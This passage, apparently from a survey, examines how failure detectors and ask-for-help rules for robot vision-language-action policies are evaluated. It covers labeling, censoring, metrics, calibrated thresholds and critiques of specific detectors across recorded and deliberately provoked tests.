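Most tests of an ask rule use recordings. Researchers let a robot attempt its tasks many times, label where it needed help, and compare the labels with the alarms the software raised or would have raised. They can try a new score or threshold on the same recordings, and nobody has to stand by to answer requests. But researchers have to decide what counts as needing help, and a detector that scores well under one definition can score poorly under another.

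### Labeling where help was needed

Recent tests mostly concern vision-language-action (VLA) models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) labeled the runs of one such model in two ways. For step labels, an expert looked at the camera image and the model's proposed action, and marked the step as needing help if the action did not contribute to the task. The outcome labels recorded only whether the robot finished the task within the allowed number of steps.

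Outcome labels are easy to collect and leave little room for dispute, but they don't show when a run went wrong. Training on them requires assuming that every failed run contains at least one step where the robot should have asked, and that successful runs contain none. This assumption fails when a robot drops a carrot, happens to pick it up again and finishes the task. Step labels show where the problem occurred, but they take an expert's time, and Karli and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may disagree about what counts as progress. A wasted movement also gets the label "needs help" even if the robot recovers by itself a moment later.

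A compromise is to label one moment in each failed run, the onset of failure. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) define it as the earliest point when the mistake that caused the failure becomes apparent. If there is no single mistake, as when the robot is stuck, they use the moment when a human operator would take over. They had Gemini, a Google model, find the onset from video, which cost about one cent per failed run.

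*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 in the same way on simulated runs of two VLA models. On average, the onset came 40 percent of the way through a failed run for one model and 48 percent for the other. If a designer takes the common shortcut of copying the outcome label to every step of a failed run, nearly half of the "failure" steps may therefore come before anything had visibly gone wrong.

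### Takeovers and missing outcomes

A run with a takeover has no usable outcome label. Statisticians call this censoring: the observation ends before the event of interest can happen.

Suppose a robot makes 100 runs, asks for help in 30 of them and gets it each time. Of the 70 runs without a request, 63 succeed and 7 fail. The 7 failures are missed requests, but the 30 requests could all have been necessary or all have been false alarms. So anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the requests could have been justified, and the robot could have made anywhere from 0 to 81 percent (30 of 37) of the requests it needed to make. Leaving out the 30 runs doesn't solve this, because it removes every justified request along with every false alarm. Counting each run with help as a prevented failure is worse, because it makes every request justified by definition.

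Human-gated data have the same gap. A takeover shows that a person expected a failure, and people differ in how long they wait.

Shadow runs, in which nobody acts on the alarms, show what happens when the robot continues after an alarm. Only the first alarm in a shadow run corresponds to a request for help in real use, because the robot would have paused there. Shadow runs also cannot show whether a person could still have rescued the task.

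A more serious limit is that the failures must be safe to allow. Godwin (2026) notes in *CalVLA* that failed attempts on a physical robot can be expensive, damage hardware or create hazards, and suggests using earlier supervised recordings, simulated failures and physical trials with conservative stop conditions. These precautions are sensible, but supervised recordings are censored wherever the supervisor stepped in, and a stop condition cuts a run off just as it becomes informative. Researchers can collect hundreds of shadow runs in which a robot drops a toy vegetable, but hardly any in which it hits a person, where a missed request matters most.

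Where some failures are tolerable, the software can ignore a random share of the requests. If it ignores one in five, the outcomes of the runs with ignored requests give an unbiased estimate of how many requests were necessary. In the example, that estimate would rest on only six runs.

### The usual measures

The standard measures are ratios of the four cases introduced earlier:

recall = justified requests / (justified requests + missed requests)

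precision = justified requests / (justified requests + false alarms)

false-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + justified silences).

Recall doesn't count unnecessary interruptions, so an alarm that is always on has perfect recall. An alarm that fires only once in a thousand failures has perfect precision if that one alarm is correct, because precision doesn't count missed failures. If failures are rare, most requests for help can be unnecessary even when the false-alarm rate is low. When help is seldom needed, a detector that never fires has high accuracy, which is the share of all cases it gets right.

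All four depend on whether the unit is a step or a run. If a detector wrongly marks 2 percent of steps, independently of one another, it interrupts about 26 percent of successful 15-step runs (1 − 0.98¹⁵).

Unlike these measures, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from high to low. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. But AUC gives full weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that interrupts 80 percent of successful runs, and a designer can't use it to choose a threshold.

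A detector can also get a high AUC just by measuring elapsed time. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. If each run is scored by the detector's highest output at any step, a detector that only counts steps separates successful and failed runs perfectly. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using scores only up to the length of the shortest run of each task.

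Calibration error measures whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The software sorts its predictions into bins and computes

calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |f̄ₖ − ȳₖ|,

where bin k holds nₖ of the N predictions, f̄ₖ is their average and ȳₖ is the observed success rate. A predictor that always gives a 50 percent chance of success has a calibration error of zero if half the runs succeed, yet it can't tell any run from any other. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore use the Brier score, the average of (f − y)², where f is the predicted chance of success and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It penalizes both poor calibration and uninformative predictions. Lower is better, and always predicting 50 percent gives 0.25.

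None of these measures reflects whether an alarm came in time. Park and colleagues report time-weighted accuracy, in which an alarm at step t of a run of T steps is credited 1 − t/T. This favors the earliest alarm, even one raised before any sign of trouble. Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as detected only if the first alarm comes at or before the labeled onset. That is closer to what a supervisor needs, but an alarm a tenth of a second before the robot drops a cup still counts as a success.

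### INSIGHT under two kinds of labels

Karli and colleagues worked with π0-FAST, a VLA model that outputs movements as a string of tokens, much as a language model outputs text. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every option. From these probabilities, their software computes four measures of uncertainty: the entropy of the probabilities (how evenly they are spread), the improbability of the chosen token, and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A small neural network takes the sequence of measures and gives a help score to each step, which is one cycle in which the robot looks, computes a short stretch of motion and carries it out.

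They recorded a robot arm doing four tasks in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot and putting a pot in the sink. They recorded 160 runs in familiar arrangements and 469 with moved or unfamiliar objects, and added 500 simulated runs on LIBERO. They trained one detector on step labels and another on outcomes alone. For comparison, they used conformal prediction to set a threshold on the model's entropy, aiming to miss at most 20 percent of the cases that needed help. The results below are for the 160 familiar runs.

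| Detector | Accuracy, steps | Precision, steps | Recall, steps | Accuracy, runs | Precision, runs | Recall, runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on step labels | 0.887 | 0.800 | 0.784 | 0.756 | 0.642 | 0.957 |
| Trained on outcomes | 0.762 | 0.853 | 0.185 | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.733 |
| Entropy threshold from step labels | 0.484 | 0.323 | 0.818 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 1.000 |
| Entropy threshold from outcomes | 0.502 | 0.324 | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.774 |

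Scored against step labels, the detector trained on outcomes has an accuracy of 0.762 but finds fewer than one in five of the steps that needed help. The published figures imply that a little over a quarter of all steps needed help, so a detector that never asked for help would have had an accuracy of about 0.72.

On outcome labels, the same detector raises an alarm in 73 percent of failed runs and has the highest accuracy in the table. The two results are compatible because the robot may take many bad steps in a row in a failed run, and one alarm among them is enough to count the run as detected. A supervisor also needs only one request if it comes early enough, so recall over steps underrates the detector. Recall over runs overrates it because a late alarm counts as much as an early one.

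The entropy threshold set from step labels met its target miss rate, with a recall of 0.818. But it also marked about 64 percent of the steps that needed no help and raised at least one alarm in every run, successful or not, so a supervisor would have learned nothing from it.

Karli and colleagues also measured when and how often each detector fired.

| Detector | First request in failed runs (step) | Requests per failed run | Requests per successful run | Steps with a request, failed runs | Steps with a request, successful runs |
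|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on step labels | 5.6 | 7.1 | 0.71 | 47.2% | 4.7% |
| Trained on outcomes | 7.9 | 1.6 | 0.12 | 10.5% | 0.8% |
| Entropy threshold from outcomes | 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.46 | 11.8% | 3.1% |

The request counts and rates imply that a run lasted about 15 steps. On average, the detector trained on step labels made its first request a little over a third of the way through a failed run, and the one trained on outcomes about halfway. Based on the precision and recall over runs, however, the detector trained on step labels would have interrupted roughly four in ten successful runs, compared with about one in ten for the other. The average time of the first request leaves out failed runs with no request, and without a label for when each failure began, it is unclear whether step 5.6 was early enough.

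All the detectors did worse when objects were moved or unfamiliar. Recall over steps fell from 0.784 to 0.427 for the detector trained on step labels. The entropy threshold set from step labels again fired in every run, but its recall was 0.748, below its target. This is unsurprising because the new runs no longer resembled the calibration runs.

The simulated runs came from a version of the model fine-tuned on different tasks. Karli and colleagues applied their detectors to these runs without retraining. The detector trained on step labels from all the real runs detected 72 percent of the simulated failures with a precision of 0.848, while one trained on the simulation detected 91 percent. They take this as evidence that uncertainty signals carry over between environments. But the amount of training data mattered a lot. The same detector trained only on the 160 familiar runs detected 39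 percent of the failures.

### Alarms before the onset of failure

Podolinsky and colleagues built their detector, VLA-TuG, to raise the alarm before the onset. It reads the VLA model's hidden state, the numbers the network computes as it turns images into actions. A small recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, converts these numbers into a failure score. The simulated data consist of 3,180 annotated runs of two recent models, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, and 1,537 of those runs failed. Another 399 runs, including 254 failures, come from a physical arm on eight tabletop tasks.

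Their main idea is to label every step of a failed run up to the onset as positive for training, and to ignore the steps after it. They reason that training on later steps would teach the network what a failed run looks like, whereas an early alarm requires recognizing a run that is about to fail.

Researchers tested this by training the same network on different labels. They scored it by the area under the curve of early detections against false alarms, counting only false-alarm rates up to 40 percent and scaled so that a perfect detector scores 100. When the test tasks required a skill absent from training, the network scored 39.0 with labels up to the onset, 21.6 with the failure label on every step, and 17.0 with labels concentrated on the steps from just before the onset to the end. On new tasks that used familiar skills, it scored 40.2 and 38.4 with the first two kinds of label, a difference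 within the spread between experiments.

Park and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the same problem. They regard the steps before the onset as normal behavior that outcome labels wrongly mark as failure, and they train their detector to keep its score low until the onset and then raise it sharply. Both groups report improvements over labeling every step. They probably disagree because they count success differently. Park and colleagues' main measure accepts an alarm at any time in a failed run, so a clear signal after the mistake is enough, while Podolinsky and colleagues give no credit for an alarm that late.

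VLA-TuG's scores are modest on the paper's own measure, where a detector whose early-detection rate equals its false-alarm rate would score 20. On tasks outside the training set, VLA-TuG scored between 39.0 and 47.9 in simulation and 25.8 on the physical arm. The strongest earlier method scored 25.1 on the arm, and results varied by more than ten points between experiments, so VLA-TuG's 0.7-point lead there means little. The "up to 30 percent" improvement in the abstract is a relative increase, from 30.1 to 39.0 on new skills.

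These results also depend on when Gemini placed the onset. Podolinsky and colleagues tested shifting every onset one second later and two seconds later, which lets more alarms count as early. VLA-TuG kept its rank among the methods in the main simulated benchmark, but on the arm, the earlier method overtook it when the onsets moved by one second.

VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp or the wrong target, which could help a person know what to look for. When it raised an alarm on an unfamiliar simulated task, the correct class was among its top three predictions 56 to 60 percent of the time, averaged over classes. Always naming the three most common classes achieved 39 to 43 percent.

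### Bounding misses and false alarms together

The conformal thresholds described earlier limit either false alarms or misses. Podolinsky and colleagues use a procedure called Learn then Test to limit both. The user states a maximum false-alarm rate α and a minimum early-detection rate β. For each candidate threshold, the software counts the false alarms in successful calibration runs and the early detections in failed ones. It then computes how likely such good counts would be if the threshold actually violated one of the limits, and accepts the threshold only if this is very unlikely. With probability of at least 90 percent, every accepted threshold satisfies

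false-alarm rate ≤ α and early-detection rate ≥ β

on new runs from the same source as the calibration runs. If no threshold passes, the software abstains, and the designer knows before deployment that the detector cannot support the requested limits.

They tested this in 14 simulated experiments, each with its own division into familiar and unseen tasks or its own random split of the data. For each false-alarm limit, they report the highest early-detection target the software could certify in at least half the experiments. Every certified experiment met both the limit and the target on familiar tasks, but fewer did on unseen tasks, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

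| False-alarm limit | Early-detection target | Experiments certified | False-alarm limit held, unseen tasks | Early-detection target held, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
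| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In the abstract, Podolinsky and colleagues write that the limits on missed detections and false alarms hold on unseen tasks in up to 86 percent of runs. In the introduction, they apply the same figure to false alarms alone. Their detailed results support the narrower claim, since the false-alarm limit held in six of seven experiments, or 86 percent. They don't report how often both limits held together, but the separate counts at the 15 percent limit imply that both held in four or five of the seven.

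The abstract states that the bounds held in at most 21 percent of runs for the baseline methods, but the detailed results include higher figures. A conformal threshold that varies over time stayed within the 15 percent limit in 29 percent of experiments. At a limit of 10 percent, a constant conformal threshold succeeded in half the experiments, while Learn then Test certified none. The comparison is also uneven, because the baselines were scored on all 14 experiments and VLA-TuG only on those where it did not abstain, which may have been the easier ones.

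Much of VLA-TuG's advantage comes from raising few alarms. At the 15 percent limit, its false-alarm rate on familiar tasks was only 5.3 percent, so the rate could rise on unseen tasks without exceeding the limit. On unseen tasks, the rate was 9.8 percent, and VLA-TuG detected only 27 percent of failures before the onset. The constant conformal threshold, applied to the same score, detected 51 percent, but its false-alarm rate was 26 percent.

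The two limits together give a lower bound on precision. With π as the share of runs that fail,

precision ≥ βπ / (βπ + α(1 − π)).

At the 15 percent setting, the bound is 58 percent, about the same as the share of all runs that failed. This is because the formula reduces to the failure rate, π, when α and β are equal. The bound therefore guarantees only that an alarm is at least as informative as knowing the failure rate. The actual precision was much higher, at 93 percent on familiar tasks and 86 percent on unseen ones.

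Podolinsky and colleagues describe the shares on unseen tasks as trends rather than precise rates, because several experiments used the same unseen tasks. They could not run this test on the physical arm because each experiment there had only 12 to 14 successful calibration runs, too few to certify a useful pair of limits.

### Choosing the signal

VLA-TuG uses hidden states, and Karli and colleagues' detector uses token probabilities. Several groups have found that the model's own confidence, a simpler signal, does not work as an alarm. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues computed summaries of action probabilities, such as averages, maxima and average entropies, for three VLA models. On unseen tasks, these scores had an AUC between 0.40 and 0.63, mostly close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

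They give a plausible reason. When a robot moves with an empty gripper, it doesn't matter whether the gripper is open or closed. If the demonstrators opened and closed it at random, a model that imitates them perfectly will be very uncertain about the gripper and still succeed. Uncertainty about an action predicts failure only if the action matters for the task, and recorded outcomes are one way to learn when an action matters.

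SAFE (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on the hidden states of the VLA model, labelling every step with the run's final outcome. It sets its threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues re-ran the recurrent version on LIBERO and two sets of real runs from the SAFE project: 532 on a WidowX arm, and 60 on each of 13 tasks on a Franka arm. The AUC on unseen tasks ranged from 0.57 to 0.86.

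Their own method, temporal-difference calibration, changes how the network learns from the outcome. At the last step T, the predicted chance of success f should match the outcome y. At every earlier step, it should match the network's own prediction one step later:

loss = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ⁻¹ (fₜ − fₜ₊₁)² + (f_T − y)².

During training, the software holds the later prediction fixed and adjusts the earlier one, so information about the outcome spreads backward through the run, as it does in ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate. A promising start to a failed run doesn't have to get a low score if similar starts often lead to success. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that the predictor with the lowest expected Brier score is the policy's true chance of success given everything seen so far. This kind of training estimates the same chance.

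The new loss improved the Brier score of SAFE's recurrent network on unseen tasks in five of six combinations of model and test set, but it improved the AUC in only three. On the Franka arm, where half the runs failed, the Brier score improved from 0.288, which is worse than always predicting 50 percent, to 0.215. For OpenVLA, an open VLA model from 2024, the Brier score on unseen LIBERO tasks improved from 0.255 to 0.218, while the AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.65. An ask rule with a single threshold depends on how well the scores rank runs, which AUC measures, and better probabilities do not guarantee a better ranking.

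The method also works on action probabilities alone, which is useful when a company sells access to a model but keeps its hidden states private. A recurrent network trained this way reached an AUC of 0.57 to 0.83 on unseen tasks, whereas simple averages of the same kind of data had given near-chance results. However, a predictor trained on OpenVLA in simulation did not transfer to the WidowX arm, where its AUC was 0.54. This conflicts with Karli and colleagues' more positive result on transfer, though they used a different model and went from a real robot to simulation.

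FAIL-Detect and FIPER, both from 2025, train without failed runs. FAIL-Detect learns what successful runs look like and treats unfamiliar observations as a warning. FIPER samples several actions from the policy at each step and treats a wide spread as one sign of trouble. Park and colleagues re-implemented the LogpZO score from FAIL-Detect and the ACE score from FIPER, and compared them with SAFE and their own method, Hide-and-Seek. They measured balanced accuracy on unseen tasks; guessing would score 0.5.

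| Score | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, simulation | π0.5, simulation | π0.5, real cube tasks | π0.5, real kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect's LogpZO | 0.545 | 0.681 | 0.674 | 0.660 | 0.837 |
| FIPER's ACE | 0.604 | 0.609 | 0.591 | – | – |
| SAFE, recurrent | 0.686 | 0.609 | 0.484 | 0.714 | 0.595 |
| SAFE, step by step | 0.775 | 0.801 | 0.641 | 0.797 | 0.878 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.834 | 0.892 | 0.713 | 0.914 | 0.972 |

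Detectors that learn from failures usually do better, but LogpZO beats both versions of SAFE in the simulated tests with π0.5, and it beats the recurrent version by a wide margin on the real kitchen tasks. To compare the methods on equal terms, Park and colleagues added failed runs to FAIL-Detect's training data, so the comparison is not a fair test of FAIL-Detect as designed. They left ACE out of the physical tests because sampling ten actions at every step took too long.

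These figures count an alarm as correct if it comes at any point in a failed run. On cube tasks it was trained on, the step-by-step version of SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 0.992. Its time-weighted accuracy on the same runs was 0.847, because many of the correct alarms came well into the run.

Godwin's CalVLA takes another route and retrains the policy itself so that its confidence reflects its prospects. The training data are pairs of moments from successful and failed runs of the same task, taken at about the same fraction of the way through. With c as the model's average confidence in its chosen action, the loss for each pair is

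loss = max(0, 0.2 − c_success + c_failure)²,

which is zero once the successful run has at least 0.2 more confidence than the failed one. Godwin trained OpenVLA on 350 simulated starting arrangements and tested it on another 100. Before training, confidence had an AUC of 0.449, so failed runs tended to have slightly higher confidence than successful ones. After training, the same measure of confidence had an AUC of 0.733.

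The number of successful test runs fell from 58 in 100 to an average of 55 over three repetitions of the training. The drop could be chance, but retraining a policy to improve its alarm can also change its actions, so the alarm and the actions have to be tested together. A simple linear readout of the unchanged model's hidden state, which leaves the robot's behavior as it was, reached an AUC of 0.644, and Godwin could not rule out that the readout and retraining work equally well. He also set no alarm threshold, so his results show how well the methods rank runs, but not how many requests the robot would miss.

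## Tests that make the robot confidently wrong

Recorded runs contain only the failures that happened to occur, often for unclear reasons. In a provoked test, researchers change one thing on purpose, such as the teacher's goal or the position of a cup, keep everything else the same, and check whether the uncertainty score rises. If the robot then makes a confident error, they know what caused it. The cause matters because a score that detects one kind of change can miss another.

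### The teacher changes the goal

Expert shift occurs when, for example, a robot has learned to put a cup in one place and its teacher now wants the cup somewhere else. The scene looks the same, so any score computed only from what the robot senses doesn't change. The robot can detect the shift only when the teacher corrects it.

Zhao and colleagues simulated an expert shift. They trained a policy on 10 demonstrations of moving a cup to one goal, then ran 15 episodes of two attempts each, retraining the policy after every episode. From episode 5 on, the simulated teacher wanted the cup at a second goal. At each step, the teacher also had a 20 percent chance of giving the right action unprompted. They compared ConformalDAgger, which widens an interval around the robot's action when corrections fall outside it, with SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and a three-network EnsembleDAgger. They tuned every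 method to ask rarely before the shift.

Before the shift, the teacher intervened at about 20 percent of steps, which is simply the preset rate of unprompted feedback. In episode 5, the share rose to about 60 percent with ConformalDAgger and about 30 percent with EnsembleDAgger. If requests and unprompted feedback are independent, the share r of steps at which the robot itself asked follows from

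intervention share = 1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − r).

This gives 50 percent for ConformalDAgger and about 13 percent for the ensemble.

To compare the two methods' intervals, Zhao and colleagues gave the ensemble an interval of three standard deviations around its average action. At worst, this interval missed every correct action, while ConformalDAgger's missed 40 percent. An ensemble can miss this badly when its networks agree on a wrong action. For example, suppose three networks propose moving 9, 10 and 11 millimeters to the right. Their standard deviation is 0.8 millimeters, so the interval runs from about 7.6 to 12.4. If the new goal requires a move of 10 millimeters to the left, the correct action is far outside the interval.

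ConformalDAgger's advantage here comes from updating its interval after each correction rather than from judging the scene better. The ensemble's score stays fixed until the next retraining. ConformalDAgger also asks for help more often, which gives it more training data. An episode has at most 200 steps, so interventions at 60 percent of them supply up to 120 new examples, enough to replace 40 percent of the 300 kept for training. The ensemble's interventions, at 30 percent of steps, supply up to half as many. The extra data may be why the policy learned the new goal faster with ConformalDAgger, and the experiment does not show that its requests came at especially useful moments.

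LazyDAgger used even more of the teacher's time than ConformalDAgger, probably because of its rule for ending a takeover. The teacher keeps control until the robot's action is close to the teacher's own, and after a change of goal the two actions differ too much.

The result was weaker when the goal moved gradually, in three smaller steps at episodes 5, 8 and 11. ConformalDAgger asked for help more than EnsembleDAgger only at the second step. In another test, Zhao and colleagues changed the arm's starting position instead of the goal. ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger performed about equally well, and marginally better than the other two methods. An ensemble can detect unfamiliar positions by itself, whereas ConformalDAgger has to wait for corrections.

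Zhao and colleagues also tested a physical arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard with a sponge. A person gave 50 demonstrations with straight strokes, then either continued with straight strokes or changed to a zigzag during 25 interactive runs. With the zigzag, ConformalDAgger requested a total of about 35 timesteps of human feedback, well above its total with straight strokes, while EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger requested only slightly more. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy produced the clearest zigzag, judged by eye.

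LazyDAgger's requests on the arm followed a similar pattern to ConformalDAgger's, but LazyDAgger did not make them in every run, so it collected less data. The "ensemble" on the arm was three actions sampled from a single policy. The spread of such samples measures how varied the demonstrated actions were, not how much separately trained networks disagree. The whiteboard trial is therefore weak evidence about real ensembles.

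### The robot has a wrong habit

A policy can also be wrong in a scene it knows well. If the car ahead has nearly always continued straight in the training data, all members of an ensemble learn to follow it, and they still agree when it turns. This would explain why the ensemble gave no warning in the driving example described earlier.

Cai and colleagues designed their method, AIM, to detect such errors by predicting where the robot's action differs from the teacher's. They compared it with other methods in a driving simulator and in a grid world where the agent opens doors on its way to a goal. Each method could use the teacher for up to 2,000 steps. For human-gated methods, every step the teacher watched counted toward this limit, so in the driving task they trained on 2,000 steps in total, compared with about 7,700 for AIM.

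| Method | Who decides | Success, driving | Intervention rate, driving | Success, grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated teacher | – | 84% | – | 78% |
| Copying demonstrations | – | 33% | – | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | Teacher | 61% | 45% | 20% |
| PVP | Teacher | 62% | 19% | 34% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Robot | 60% | 55% | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| AIM | Robot | 82% | 24% | 63% |

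AIM succeeds much more often than the other methods, although the figures come from the best version of the policy saved during each training run, which inflates every method's results. Part of AIM's lead comes from a feature that spreads the predicted need for help back to earlier states, as ThriftyDAgger does with risk. Without this feature, AIM's success rate in the driving task fell from 82 to 57 percent.

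The claim that AIM asks less often is weaker. AIM asked less often than EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger during the first 4,000 steps, but ThriftyDAgger asked slightly less often over the whole training. AIM's threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores on states the robot has visited, so about 5 percent of those states stay above it however good the policy becomes. Takeovers can still get shorter as the two actions come to agree.

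No people took part in these experiments. The teacher was a neural network that Cai and colleagues had trained for 20 million steps. In the first two runs, from which AIM learns when a teacher intervenes, this network took over whenever

‖robot's action − teacher's action‖² > ε.

AIM's training labels use the same formula, so the experiment shows that AIM can learn the kind of rule it assumes. People also take over because they are nervous, impatient or anticipating a danger further ahead, and they react late.

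Cai and colleagues call a state safety-critical if the teacher's action, a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration, has a length above 0.5. They measure the deviation ratio, the share of these states in which the robot's action differs from the teacher's by more than the margin ε. This ratio fell faster with AIM than with EnsembleDAgger or ThriftyDAgger. Cai and colleagues conclude that fixed uncertainty thresholds make the robot ask too rarely when safety is at risk.

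The deviation ratio cannot show this, because it leaves out whether the robot asked. Let D be the ratio and a the share of deviations at which the robot requests help. If every deviation requires help, then

missed requests per safety-critical state = D(1 − a).

With D = 0.4, the result is 0.4 for a robot that never asks and 0 for one that always asks. The ratio is therefore only an upper limit on missed requests. A lower ratio mainly shows that the policy now acts more like its teacher.

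The robot doesn't need help every time it deviates from the teacher. A harmless difference in steering can count as a deviation, and the definition of a safety-critical state also covers hard acceleration on an empty road. The teacher failed in 16 percent of its own test drives, so the robot is not always wrong when it deviates.

Large models behave similarly. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) told a simulated arm controlled by the VLA model π0 not to do its usual task, and counted a run as successful if the task remained undone. The success rate fell from above 90 percent under normal instructions to between 50 and 60 percent, so the robot did what it had been told not to do in at least four runs in ten. Adding such runs to a failure detector's training data did not improve it.

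### A new fault or a changed scene

An ordinary classifier learns a boundary between safe and risky images in its training data. A new kind of image still falls on one side of that boundary and can be far from it, where the classifier is most confident. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values from nearby known examples, also gives a standard deviation for each prediction, which grows with distance from the known examples.

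Vanc, Franzese and colleagues (2025), in *ILeSiA*, compared the two as risk monitors for an arm that replays recorded motions, such as picking up a peg or opening a small door. One network compresses each camera image to 12 numbers. From these and the time elapsed in the motion, the Gaussian process predicts a risk μ, where 0 means safe and 1 means risky, along with a standard deviation σ. The final score is

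r = μ + σ, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

and the robot pauses when r exceeds 0.5. Far from all examples, μ returns to 0, so only σ can trigger a pause there. With only safe images to learn from, the model would call everything safe, so Vanc and colleagues added plain black and plain white images labeled as risky.

The monitors learned from 18 runs of the arm, some with deliberate faults such as a missing peg. The tests used 90 runs with the same kinds of fault and 30 in which a hand or tangled cables appeared for the first time. The Gaussian process and an ordinary neural network did about equally well on the known faults. The Gaussian process also detected the hands and cables, which the network did not recognize reliably.

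The tests took place in a laboratory without lighting changes or camera shake, and a hand in front of the camera is a large change. Subtler faults are harder to detect. When Vanc and colleagues gradually turned the peg, the score crossed its threshold at about 30 degrees, beyond which the grasp failed. But the image compression often blurred the peg's rotation, and once it left out the peg and caused a false alarm. Keeping more than 16 numbers per image made the Gaussian process uncertain even about familiar scenes.

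Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, use the variance of a Gaussian process on its own, without any prediction of risk. They apply it to the hidden states of SmolVLA, a small VLA model, which they leave unchanged. For a hidden state z and the hidden states Z from the demonstrations, the score is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z).

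Here k measures similarity and falls from 1 toward 0 with distance, K holds the similarities among the demonstrations, and λ is a small constant. With a single demonstration at distance d and a negligible λ, this becomes

u = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²),

where ℓ sets the scale. The score is 0 at the demonstration itself, 0.63 at distance ℓ and 0.98 at distance 2ℓ.

Keller and colleagues changed one part of a simulated task at a time and measured how well the scores separated changed starting situations from unchanged ones. They tested one version of the score on hidden states from the layers that process images and instructions, and another on hidden states from the layers that produce actions. For comparison, they measured disagreement between two separately trained policies. The results below are AUC values, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

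| Change | Score from action layers | Score from image and instruction layers | Disagreement of two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction strongly reworded | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Wrist camera image blacked out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction from another task, its objects absent | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Main camera moved by 4 cm and 6° | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
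| Target object turned by 90° | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Reported arm position off by 3 cm | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Mild noise on both camera images | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

All three scores respond strongly to changed words and a missing image, and much less to a turned object or a faulty position reading. A separate score computed only from the robot's reported position detected the 3-centimeter offset perfectly. A supervisor could use separate scores like this one to decide which input to check, but such scores can miss unfamiliar combinations. When the robot received an instruction from another task, the separate scores for words and images stayed at 0.50, because each input was familiar by itself. Only scores from the later layers, where the model has combined its inputs, detected the mismatch.

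A detectable change can still be harmless. Mild image noise, for example, caused no observed loss of success. The action-layer score detected some changes almost perfectly, but their effects ranged from a drop of less than 20 percentage points in the success rate to complete failure. It detected some changes to the scene only moderately well, yet these lowered the success rate by about 40 points. Across all the changes, detection and loss of success were strongly correlated (0.75 to 0.79), but the correlation depends on which changes Keller and colleagues chose.

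They also tested whether the robot would do better by calling a helper, a second policy trained with some of the same kinds of changes. With a blacked-out wrist camera, the helper succeeded in 50 percent of runs, while the first policy always failed. With a strongly reworded instruction, the helper succeeded in 58 percent of runs, compared with 13 percent for the first policy. But when an obstacle hid part of the target, the helper did 9 percentage points worse than the first policy, so the robot would gain nothing by asking it for help in that situation.

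Within tasks, the action-layer score reached 0.46 and the two-policy disagreement score reached 0.40, on a scale where 0 means handing over cases at random and 1 means choosing them with hindsight. In a related experiment with unmodified starting situations, no score exceeded 0.11. In that experiment, 44 percent of the variation in outcomes occurred between repeated runs from the same start, which left little for any score to predict. Deliberately changing the starting situation gives a score something to detect, but it can make the score look better than it would in ordinary use. The helper also took over before the run began, so the test did not measure handovers in the middle of a task.

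To improve SAFE, the hidden-state detector described earlier, Rajaprakash and colleagues added runs with deliberate changes, either extra objects in the scene or reworded instructions, to both the training and calibration data. They tested the new version, SAFECAST, in simulation and on a physical arm under further changes, including new objects, clutter and different lighting. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over nine thresholds.

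| Detector | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, physical arm | π0-FAST, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in every run | 0.527 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.765 |
| SAFE | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| Changed runs in training only | 0.752 | 0.869 | 0.584 | 0.811 |
| SAFECAST | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.541 | 0.805 |

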